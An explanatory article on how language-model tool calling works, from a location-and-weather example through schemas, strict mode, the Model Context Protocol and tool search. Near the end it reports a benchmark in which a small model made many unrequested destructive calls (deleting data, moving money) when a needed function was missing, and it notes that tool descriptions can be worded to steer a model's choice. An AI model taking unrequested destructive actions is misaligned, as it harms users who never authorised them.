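# Tool calling for language model agents: tool definitions, chained arguments, and location and weather lookups

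## What a tool call is and how the loop works

Tool calling, or function calling, connects a large language model to other software. A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up today's weather, read a company's database or send an email. With tool calling, a developer describes a set of functions to the model, and the model can write a request to run one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Developers usually use the term "language model agent" for a model that works through a task this way, often over many calls.

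A tool is a function offered to the model. The application is the program that sends the user's question to the model, runs the tools, and displays the answer.

### One question, two tools

In the standard teaching example, a user asks, "What is the weather like where I am?" and the model has two tools, `get_location` and `get_weather`. The example is a good one because the model needs both tools. `get_weather` requires a place, which the user has not given and only `get_location` can supply. Anthropic's *Tool use examples*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, worked through this case in 2024 for the Claude 3 generation, and the 2025 edition for Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it almost unchanged. Newer models have replaced both, but the messages have barely changed. The samples in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, which use Claude Opus 5.5, have the same main fields.

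The application first sends the model the question and a definition of each tool. A definition contains a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields a call may contain and their types. The schema of `get_location` is empty because the tool takes no input. It works from the user's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. When calling `get_weather`, the model must supply one argument, a location written as city and state, and may also supply a temperature unit.

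The model responds with a tool call. In Anthropic's format, with the identifier shortened, the call is a few fields of JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1", "name": "get_location", "input": {}}
```

Nothing has happened in the outside world at this point. The call is only text, and with it comes a stop reason, `tool_use`, which signals that the model's output has ended for now and that a result is due. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The application has to find the function with that name, run it and send back what it returns, the tool result:

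```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_1", "content": "San Francisco, CA"}
```

The identifier matches a result to its call, which matters mainly when a model writes several calls in one response. For example, if a user wants both the weather and the time in New York, the application must return each result under its own identifier. The location and weather calls cannot run in parallel, because the weather call depends on the result of the location call.

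The application does not send the result alone. It sends a new request containing the definitions, the original question, the model's own call and the result, because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI prescribes the same procedure in its current guide, although its interface also lets an application cite the previous response by identifier and leave the storage to OpenAI. With the city now in the text, the model writes its second call:

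```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_2", "name": "get_weather",
 "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "fahrenheit"}}
```

The model takes the city from the first result but has no source for the unit. The user expressed no preference, the field is optional, and Anthropic's commentary on the example describes the value as a guess.

The application runs this call too and returns "59°F (15°C), mostly cloudy". On the third request, the model writes an ordinary answer that gives the temperature and cloud cover and suggests a light jacket. The two tool calls took three requests to the model, each longer than the one before.

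In code, this is a short loop. While the stop reason is `tool_use`, the application runs the tools the model has named and sends the conversation back with the results. Any other stop reason ends the loop, though the answer may be unfinished because the output hit a length limit or the model refused. Much larger systems use the same loop, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which repeats it until a task is complete.

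Sometimes the model's provider runs the tool. Anthropic does this for web search and some other tools, and its servers may run several searches before the application receives anything. This leaves the application with less to do, but the model still writes the request and other software acts on it.

### What the model has to go on

The model must infer what a tool does and what its output means from the tool's definition and the text the tool returns, because it never receives the tool's code. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's servers write the definitions into the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation. OpenAI does much the same.

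A tool result can contain very little information. In Anthropic's simpler example, which uses only `get_weather`, the model requests the weather in San Francisco in Celsius, the application returns "15 degrees", and the model reports 15 degrees Celsius. The result contains no unit, so the model relies on the one in its own call. If the weather service had ignored that field and replied in Fahrenheit, the model's answer would have been wrong, and nothing in it would have shown the error. One code sample in the 2024 documentation has a similar problem, returning "65 degrees", presumably a Fahrenheit figure, to a call for Celsius.

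The tool definitions, the user's question, the calls and their results must all fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once. OpenAI counts tool definitions against this limit and charges for them as input. The cost is trivial for two small tools, but not for hundreds of tools or for a weather service that returns a week of hourly readings when the user wanted one temperature.

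### From research prototypes to a standard feature

Researchers had language models using tools before the large providers offered tool calling as a standard feature. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, did this mainly by prompting. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few worked examples in which a written thought leads to an action and the action leads to an observation, and the model continued the pattern on new questions. For factual questions, its three actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer.

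On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right. Acting without written thoughts got 25.7%, and reasoning without access to Wikipedia got 29.4%. On Fever, where the task is to judge whether claims are true, ReAct scored higher than both. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failures by hand and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of those with it. However, 23% of the failures with Wikipedia came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

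*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes ReAct's explanation for its gains. It attributes the method's success on sequential tasks, such as the household text game AlfWorld, to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems. Changes as small as a synonym in the examples could disrupt the method's performance. If this is right, the written thoughts contributed less than Yao and colleagues believed. The critique does not apply to the loop itself, since a model can still request an action and continue from the text that comes back.

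Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, built tool use into a model's training instead. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert candidate calls into ordinary web text. The calls went to five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. The researchers then ran every call and kept those that helped the model predict the words that followed. To measure this, let L⁺ be the model's prediction error, or loss, when it has both the call and its result in front of it. Let L⁻ be the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. A call stayed in the training text only if

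L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers chose for each tool. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. The less promising "Who was last time I was with?" scored −1.23.

The trained model generated text until it produced a marker showing that a tool's result should come next. A program then called the tool and inserted the result into the text, and the model continued from there. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems, the model scored 40.4 with its tools and 14.8 without them. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0.

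Toolformer could not have handled the weather question, though. Schick and colleagues generated the training calls for each tool independently, so the training data had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input. In their tests, they also allowed at most one call per question. They noticed this limitation on questions about facts that change over time, where the best approach would have been to get the date from the calendar and then use it in a query, just as the weather question requires getting the location and then using it to look up the weather.

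Tool calling became a regular feature of a commercial service on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to recognise when a request needs a function and to write arguments that fit the function's definition. One of its examples turned a question about the weather in Boston into a call to `get_current_weather`. Willison (2023), a software developer, described the process that same day, and his description is still accurate. The developer sends schemas, the model returns JSON, and the developer's code runs the function and passes back the result.

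### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling settled how a model requests a tool, but someone still had to connect each tool to each application. A weather service might need four connectors to reach the users of four AI products. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) offered an open standard to solve this problem. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the weather service runs a server that offers its tools, and any application that supports the protocol can use them. The application requests the server's list of tools and gives their definitions to the model. The model writes calls as before, and the application forwards them to the server.

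Anthropic's competitors also adopted the standard. When Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, among others. It also reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main kits. Downloads are only a rough measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but use has clearly grown.

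The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol is the largest since its launch. In the previous version, an application connecting to a remote server first sent an opening request, and the server could reply with a session identifier, which every later request had to carry. A service running on many machines then had to route each user back to the same machine or keep a store of sessions that all the machines could read. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the new version removes the opening exchange and the session, and a tool call is a single message. Each request includes the protocol version and a description of the application that sent it, so any machine can answer.

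Other parts of the protocol had to change to match. A server sometimes needs something from the user in the middle of a call, such as a confirmation or a missing value. It used to hold a connection open while it waited, but now it returns a result that lists what it needs, and the application repeats the original call with the user's answers attached.

Some tools, such as a shopping basket, need to keep track of earlier calls. The server can return a handle, which is a short identifier such as `basket_id`, in a tool result, and the model supplies it as an argument in later calls. The maintainers consider this better than a hidden session because the handle is in the text, where the model can use it with other tools. They cite practical experience but give no measurements. One drawback is that the server can't find the right basket if the model copies the identifier incorrectly.

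### Where the example can go wrong

The model may choose the wrong tool, which Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* attributes to ambiguous descriptions. It may also guess an argument. If the user asks only "What's the weather?" and there is no `get_location` tool, some Claude models may fill in New York, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. One tool may return a correct value in a format the next tool can't use, such as "San Francisco, CA" when a weather service expects coordinates. A result can also be misleading, because an IP address may point to an office network in another city, and the weather report for that city will look normal. Finally, a call can do something the user did not want, such as sharing their location or sending an email, which is why OpenAI was already advising developers in 2023 to include a confirmation step before actions with real-world impact.

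## How a tool definition is written and shown to the model

Because the model never receives a tool's code, a developer who writes a tool definition is also writing part of the prompt. Here is a short definition of `get_weather` in Anthropic's format, close to the samples in the providers' documentation:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the weather for a place.",
  "input_schema": {
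    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City and state, e.g. Boston, MA"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    }
  }
}
```

### The fields

The model uses a tool's name to help infer what the function does. Anthropic allows names of up to 128 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. The description is free text, and no software checks that it matches the function.

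The input schema uses JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. Its `type` line requires the arguments to be an object, which is a set of named fields, and `properties` lists those fields. `location` can be any string, while the `enum` list restricts `unit` to two values. A call must include every field in the `required` list and may omit the others, so `unit` is optional.

The schema doesn't enforce the phrase "City and state", which is only a description. A program checking the call would accept "Boston, MA", "Boston" and "my house", since all three are strings.

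OpenAI's format and the one in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a page of the July 2026 specification, share this core. They differ in the following ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the input schema | `input_schema` | `parameters` | `inputSchema` |
| Strict mode | `strict` | `strict` | none, but servers must validate inputs |
| Sample calls | `input_examples` | no separate field | no separate field |
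| Output schema | no field | no field | `outputSchema` |
| Location in the sample `get_weather` | city and state | city and country | city name or zip code |

The last row matters most for writing a correct call. The three tools have the same name, but each expects a place in a different form, so general familiarity with weather tools is not enough.

A tool without inputs, such as `get_location`, still needs a schema. The Model Context Protocol recommends an object type with `additionalProperties` set to false, which accepts only an empty object. Without that setting, a call with invented fields would also be valid.

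An output schema describes what the tool returns. In the protocol's sample, `get_weather_data` must return a temperature, a humidity value and a text description of conditions, and the schema's description of the temperature specifies Celsius. Servers must return results that fit the schema, and applications should check them. An output schema would partly help with the bare "15 degrees" in Anthropic's example, but a validator can confirm only that the temperature is a number, not that it is in Celsius.

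The model may never see the output schema either, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats have no field for it. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the guide to a widely used library for running open models, notes that most models won't use information about return values even when a developer supplies it. It is therefore safest to include the unit in the result itself.

### How the definition becomes text

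A language model reads one sequence of text, so a tool definition has to become part of that sequence. Anthropic publishes the template its servers use for this. The template starts with a statement that the model has tools, followed by instructions for formatting a call, the definitions in JSON Schema, the developer's system prompt, and the tool settings. According to the formatting instructions, the servers do not strip spaces from string values, so a stray space after "Boston, MA" would reach the weather service.

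Developers can inspect this step in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model comes with a chat template, a small program that converts messages and tool definitions into text. The template in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, puts a "Tools" heading in the system message and copies in each tool's JSON schema between a pair of tags. It then adds an instruction to write every call as a JSON object, with a name and arguments, between another pair of tags.

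Other models receive a translation. For gpt-oss, its open-weight series, OpenAI converts definitions into the notation of TypeScript, a programming language. The sample in its documentation happens to use a location tool and a weather tool. In the same notation, the definition above would look roughly like this:

```typescript
// Get the weather for a place.
type get_weather = (_: {
// City and state, e.g. Boston, MA
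location: string,
unit?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;
```

The descriptions have become comments, the question mark makes `unit` optional, and the vertical bar separates the permitted values. The final `any` means the tool could return anything. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows another compact notation, in which each tool begins with the word "declaration".

Information can be lost when a chat template translates a tool definition into prompt text. In *Preserve anyOf/$ref/$defs in Gemma tool declarations*, posted on the page for one Gemma 4 model, sigjhl proposed a correction to a template that had been reducing some fields to empty type declarations. The affected fields could be null and were defined elsewhere in the schema. The developer's schema would be correct, but the prompt would omit the type of value the model should supply. Printing the finished prompt is the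 simplest way to catch this problem.

Errors can also enter earlier, because developers often generate the schema from code. Hugging Face's library builds it from a Python function's name, its argument names and types, and the comment that documents it. The library ignores the code inside the function, so if the comment lists the unit as Celsius but the function returns Fahrenheit, the library will still produce a valid definition with the wrong unit.

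### Strict mode

Without strict mode, a model usually follows the schema, but it can still misspell a field name, capitalize "celsius", or add a `country` field that the function does not accept. Strict mode prevents these errors as the model writes.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In strict mode, the software also keeps track of where the call stands in relation to the schema. It works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid call, excludes all the others, and rescales the probabilities that remain:

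p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over all s in A, if t is in A; otherwise p′(t) = 0.

After the model writes `"unit": "`, the software allows only text that begins "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Suppose the user asked for kelvin, and the model gives "kelvin" a probability of 0.6, "celsius" 0.3 and "fahrenheit" 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and real models may split these words into several tokens.) Excluding "kelvin" raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The software restricts field names, quotation marks and brackets in the same way, and it does not allow the closing bracket until every required field is present. Unless the output reaches its length limit first, the finished call will fit the schema, but in this case it will have the wrong unit.

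OpenAI recommends always using its strict mode, which accepts only some features of JSON Schema and adds two rules. Every object must forbid additional fields, and every field must appear in the `required` list. To make a field optional, the developer allows null as a value. OpenAI's sample does this for the temperature unit by adding null to the permitted types, but it leaves null out of the `enum` list. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both, so adding null to each is safer.

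Developers can also think strict mode is on when it isn't. If a definition omits `strict`, OpenAI's newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to a strict one and falls back to best effort if it can't. The older Chat Completions interface is non-strict by default. A developer who sets `strict` to true gets an error if the schema breaks the rules.

None of this guarantees that the arguments are correct. If the user is in Boston, a call with "New York, NY" as the location still passes every check, because the schema requires only a string. In strict mode, the model also can't omit a required field, so once it has begun a `get_weather` call, it has to write some location, even if it hasn't been given one.

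A better schema can rule out some arguments that make no sense. OpenAI's example is a light switch tool with two true-or-false fields, `on` and `off`, which lets a call set both to true. A single field with two permitted values would prevent this.

### Rules that connect several fields

Some weather services accept either a place name or a pair of coordinates. A latitude is useless without a longitude, and a call that contains both a name and coordinates may describe two different places. Until this year, many MCP developers had to put such rules in descriptions or in the server's code. The revision of 28 July 2026 allows input and output schemas to use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, the standard's 2020 edition, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. A schema for the weather tool can now include these lines:

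```json
"oneOf": [
  {"required": ["location"]},
  {"required": ["latitude", "longitude"]}
],
"dependentRequired": {
  "latitude": ["longitude"],
  "longitude": ["latitude"]
}
```

The `oneOf` rule accepts a call that has either a place name or a full pair of coordinates, but not both. The `dependentRequired` rule rejects a call that has only one coordinate, even if it also has a place name.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* demonstrates the change with a bank transfer tool that requires an approval code for any transfer above $10,000. The old definition has this rule only as a sentence in a description, so a validator lets a large transfer through without the code. The new definition encodes the rule with the keywords `if` and `then`. The validator then rejects the call before the banking code runs and returns an error that names the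 missing field, so the model can try again.

That demonstration checks the arguments after the model has written them. It is less certain that the model will follow such a rule when writing them. Strict modes may not support the new keywords, and the Gemma template had trouble with this kind of schema. A developer who adds a `oneOf` rule should therefore keep a plain sentence about it in the description.

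### Conventions and sample calls

A schema can constrain arguments based on each other, but not based on the user's request. For example, "Include a unit only if the user asked for one" is a sensible rule for the weather tool, but no validator can enforce it because a validator has access only to the call, not the conversation.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, uses a tool that creates support tickets to show what a schema can leave unclear. The schema requires only a title and doesn't specify how to write a due date, what a user identifier looks like, or when to include the reporter's contact details. A stricter schema could specify the first two, but when to include contact details depends on the situation. Anthropic's solution is to add sample calls to the definition. The samples are a critical bug with contact details and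 a tight escalation deadline, a feature request that names the reporter but has no contact details or deadline, and a documentation task with only a title.

For `get_weather`, Anthropic gives three samples: San Francisco in Fahrenheit, Tokyo in Celsius, and New York with no unit. These show that the unit is optional and tends to follow local custom. The description asks for a city and state, but the Tokyo sample gives the location as "Tokyo, Japan", which shows that a country can replace the state.

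In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The company does not name the model, describe the tasks or say how many there were, so it is hard to know how much another developer would gain. Anthropic expects less benefit for tools with a single obvious parameter. A simple sample uses about 20 to 50 tokens, and a complex one about 100 to 200.

OpenAI is more cautious about examples. It suggests adding them to correct recurring failures, but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It gives no figures, so developers will have to test examples on the model they use.

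### How much the wording matters

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of tool descriptions so far, examined 10,831 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. It found 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 in which the return value was not described. The most common fault, in about 73% of the servers, was a tool name that other tools also used. The protocol allows this because its rule on unique names applies only within one server. For applications that combine several servers, it recommends telling such tools apart, for example by adding the server's identifier to each name.

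To measure the effect of wording, Wang and colleagues had a language model write good and poor versions of the descriptions for ten servers. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so that names could not affect the choice, and sent 1,000 requests to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Stating clearly what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, raising the rate at which the model selected the tool from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate descriptions raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%, and complete ones from 8.4% to 14.3%. Conciseness had little effect, raising it from 9.1% to 10.6%.

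The effects varied with the request. When it was as short as "Read file", a clear purpose added 14.2 percentage points and completeness only 3.6. With long, specific requests, completeness added 8.3 points. A request like "What's the weather like?" gives the model little to match against a description, so the model has to rely mostly on the statement of purpose.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues collected groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten one 72% of the time on average, and 65% of the time among location services, the lowest of the ten groups. Random choice would give 20%, but the researchers did not check how often the model had chosen the same server before the rewrite. Since all five servers could do the job, the result measures how much a description can influence the model's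 choice more than whether the choice is correct, and a dishonest author could use the same influence. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording than gpt-4o-mini.

Other work suggests that the most important faults are easy to repair. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026), only 3.3% of the original descriptions covered when to select the tool, and 9.9% covered restrictions on parameter values. After automatic rewriting by any of three methods, at least 97% covered when to select the tool and at least 87% covered the restrictions. These figures measure what the descriptions contain, not how well a model uses them. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) tested descriptions of "skills", the capabilities to which a production system routes requests, and compared them with descriptions that people had tuned by hand. A language model rewrote the descriptions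 using cases where the system had wrongly chosen or passed over a skill, and one rewrite achieved most of the available improvement.

There is less evidence about arguments. *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-Editors* (2025) treats them separately, with one automated editor for tool descriptions and another for parameter descriptions. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched web search, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse, although the search function worked properly and every query was a valid string. Anthropic corrected this by improving the tool's description.

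### A better definition of get_weather

The definition at the start of this section is valid, and a model could use it, but it leaves a lot to guesswork. Here is a fuller version:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the current temperature, sky conditions and humidity for one place. Use it when the user asks about the weather now. It has no forecasts or past weather. If the user means where they are and has not named the place, call get_location first. The result includes the temperature unit and the full name of the matched place.",
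  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "additionalProperties": false,
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City, region and country, e.g. Portland, Oregon, USA. Omit the region if unknown."
      },
      "unit": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Include only if the user asks for a unit. By default the service uses the local one."
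      }
    }
  },
  "input_examples": [
    {"location": "Portland, Oregon, USA"},
    {"location": "Lyon, France", "unit": "fahrenheit"}
  ]
}
```

The name can stay while the application has only one weather tool, but it would need a prefix if there were several services. The description now begins with the tool's purpose and when to use it, the information that had the largest effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It includes a sentence about forecasts because a user may ask about tomorrow, and the old description, "Get the weather for a place", would fit that request just as well.

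The reference to `get_location` indicates where the model should get a missing city. The last sentence of the description specifies that the result includes a unit and a full place name. The place name would reveal if the service had matched Portland in Maine instead of Portland in Oregon. The description has to match what the function returns, so if the function returns only "15 degrees", the developer must change the function as well.

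The location now includes a country, because "city and state" does not suit most of the world. The definition also gives a rule for `unit`, which the model guessed in the original weather example. If the application's settings already contain the user's preferred unit, it is simpler to remove the field and let the code supply the value, in line with OpenAI's advice.

Strict mode and `additionalProperties` prevent malformed calls. The two sample calls show the location with and without a region, and the unit both omitted and present. They are the least certain improvement because the tool is simple, and they should be removed first if tests show no benefit. To use the definition with OpenAI's strict mode, a developer would rename `input_schema` to `parameters`, add `unit` to the required list with null as a permitted value, and change its description to ask for null when the user has no preference.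 Any sample calls would have to go into the tool's description.

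## Choosing the right tool from a large set

The weather question needs only two tools. An assistant connected to a company's code, messages and monitoring systems may have hundreds, and each extra definition makes every request longer and adds another tool the model could choose by mistake.

### What a large set costs

An application normally sends every tool definition with every request. Anthropic gives approximate counts for five common MCP servers. Two of them are for GitHub, which stores code, and Slack, which carries messages. The other three are for services that monitor running software.

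| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

If a developer adds `get_location` and `get_weather` to this set and a user asks about the weather where they are, the answer still takes three requests, so the model reads about 165,000 tokens of definitions unrelated to the weather. Adding Jira, a project tracker, would bring the set to 72,000 tokens per request, and Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000. Other sets use far fewer tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *tool search* puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000, so it is worth counting the tokens in one's own set.

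With caching, if a request starts the same way as the last one, the provider reuses its earlier processing and charges less for that part. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through 800 simulated conversations. The model processed about 68 input tokens for each output token, and 93% of the input came from the cache. But cached tool definitions still take up space in the context window.

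Large sets also lead to wrong choices. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* quotes OpenAI's 2025 advice to aim for fewer than 20 functions at a time. Both figures are rules of thumb, given without measurements. Similar tools cause many of the wrong choices, and Anthropic gives the example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

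### Clashing names

For its September 2025 survey, Microsoft launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers. It found name collisions among 775 tools. The most common name was `search`, which 32 servers used. It also found many near-duplicates, such as `web_search`, `websearch`, `google_search` and `search_google`.

An application connected to two servers that each have a `search` tool needs a rule for handling the duplicate name. OpenAI's agent library stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. Without such a rule, a call can go to the wrong service. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a user who had connected both GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, which each had a tool called `get_file_contents`. A call meant for Obsidian went to GitHub, and the user could see the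 mistake because GitHub's tool returned an error about a missing `owner`, an argument that Obsidian's tool doesn't require. With two `search` tools that each take a single `query`, the call would have succeeded and the model would have received results from the wrong service.

A prefix in a tool's name, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`, identifies the service the tool calls. OpenAI's format can also put tools in a namespace, a named group with its own description. Neither method shows which service the user means, so for a request like "find the launch plan", the model needs descriptions that explain what each service contains. Anthropic found that its test results changed depending on whether the service name came at the start or the end of a tool's name. The effect varied by model, so a naming scheme that suits one model may need retesting on the next.

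### Few broad tools or many narrow ones

Another remedy is to merge tools. Anthropic recommends having a few tools that each handle a whole task. For example, one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it could replace `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`. The model then has fewer definitions to read and fewer tools to choose from, and the lists of users and events never enter the context window. A `get_local_weather` tool could likewise find the user's city and fetch its weather in one call, so the model would not have to copy the city from one result into the next call.

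However, that tool couldn't answer a question about Paris. If its result left out the city, the user also couldn't tell when the location lookup had picked the wrong one. A developer could add fields for a place, a date, and a choice between current weather, forecasts and past weather, but only some combinations would make sense. The model would still have to make the same choice, but by filling in arguments instead of picking a tool.

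Some evidence suggests that models have more trouble with tools that take many parameters than with large sets of tools. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite write test scenarios for seven MCP servers, including the expected tool calls, and had a second model grade them. Scores fell as the average number of parameters per tool rose (a correlation of −0.60) and rose modestly with the number of tools (0.40). The server for Git, which tracks versions of code, had 33 tools with an average of 11.2 parameters and the lowest score, 0.857 out of 1. The server for Selenium, which controls web browsers, had 56 tools with an average of 1.8 parameters and scored 0.935.

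Seven servers are a small sample, and the model was writing scenarios rather than serving users. The link with parameters still held across 222 individual tools, but was weaker (−0.29). A reasonable compromise is to merge steps that always occur together and keep tools separate when they need different arguments. By that rule, `get_location` should stay separate because many weather questions already name a place.

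### Tool search, step by step

Tool search keeps the whole set available but holds most definitions back until the model looks for them. In Anthropic's version, the application still sends every definition with every request and marks the ones to hold back with `defer_loading: true`. Anthropic's servers leave those out of the text the model reads. At first, Claude has only the search tool and any definitions without the mark. If a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, Claude writes a search, shown here with a shortened identifier:

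```json
{"type": "server_tool_use", "id": "srv_1",
 "name": "tool_search_tool_regex", "input": {"pattern": "weather"}}
```

The servers compare the pattern with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. They return up to five matches unless Claude sets a different limit. Here they return one reference, which contains only the name `get_weather`. The servers replace it with the full definition, and Claude writes an ordinary `get_weather` call for the application to run. The search and the call arrive in the same response, and Claude can use the tool again later without another search. A second variant accepts a query in plain language and ranks the tools with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Developers can also supply their own search, such as one that compares meanings.

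In the version that OpenAI's *Tool search* describes, for GPT-5.4 and later models, the model starts with an outline of what is available. It reads the name and description of each namespace or MCP server, but not the details of the functions inside. If the weather tools were in a namespace called `weather`, the search would look like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_search_call", "execution": "server",
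 "arguments": {"paths": ["weather"]}}
```

OpenAI's servers add a `tool_search_output` item with the full definitions, and the model then calls `get_weather`. The model can read the name and description of a function outside any namespace from the start, so deferring the function leaves out little more than its schema. OpenAI recommends namespaces of fewer than ten functions. The application can also run the search itself, which suits tools that depend on the user's project or account. The model then stops after writing the search, and the application returns the definitions in its next request.

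In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the context window holds about 77,000 tokens before any work begins, or 8,700 with tool search. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but the figures work out to 89%. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not describe the tasks or give the number of tools in these tests. Both models date from 2025, and the newer one gained much less, so today's models may gain less still.

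Anthropic suggests using tool search when there are ten or more tools or when their definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, and keeping the three to five most-used tools always loaded. For an agent with only two weather tools, tool search would add a step and save almost no tokens.

### When the search misses

Suppose a user asks, "Do I need an umbrella?" and Claude searches for "rain". Even the fuller definition of `get_weather` in the previous section does not contain that word, so the servers return an empty list. They don't return an error, because the search itself worked. Claude may then try another word, tell the user that it can't check the weather, or answer from general knowledge. A search can also match the wrong tool. For example, searching for "forecast" would find `get_weather`, because the word appears in its description, which states that the tool has no forecasts.

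Anthropic advises developers to write tool descriptions in the words users use, and to list the available kinds of tools in the system prompt. Such a list would at least show Claude that a weather tool exists and give it a reason to search again.

In a large library, the search may find the right tool but rank it too low. The model makes the right call only if the search shows it the right tool and it then picks that tool:

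P(right call) = P(shown) × P(picked, if shown).

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* They pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, and ranked them by keyword for each of 120 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick one function from a shortlist. In the middle row, a small trained program set the length of each shortlist.

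| Functions on the list | Right one shown | Picked, if shown | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues conclude that shorter lists help the model choose. That is probably true, but the third column exaggerates the benefit, because the longer lists contain the right function for some harder requests and the shorter ones don't. For the 78 requests where the right function ranked first, and so appeared on every list, accuracy was 96.2% with the variable lists and 94.9% with five functions. Five functions gave the best overall result, so a slightly longer list seems safer for a tool that only reads data.

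Ranking gets harder as a library grows. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), doubling the library from 4,000 to 8,000 tools lowered a simple retrieval method's score from 0.496 to 0.415 on a scale that rewards finding the needed tools and leaving out the others, and all the other methods also did worse. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports a similar decline between 100 and 500 tools. It attributes the decline to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamics calculators with slightly different assumptions, that push the right tool down the list. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) proposes letting separate branches of the agent find and try out candidate tools. This makes sense for comparing weather services, but not for tools that send email.

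When a search doesn't find the tool a model needs, the model often handles its absence badly. One BFCL category withholds a needed function for part of the conversation. In its 200 conversations, Kovalenko and Redchych counted 129 unrequested destructive calls by xLAM-2-3B, a small open model, compared with 17 in the ordinary category. They define destructive calls as those that delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model passed none of the conversations with a missing function, but it passed only 17.2% of the ordinary ones, so the missing function was not its only problem.

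### Calling when nothing fits, and declining when something does

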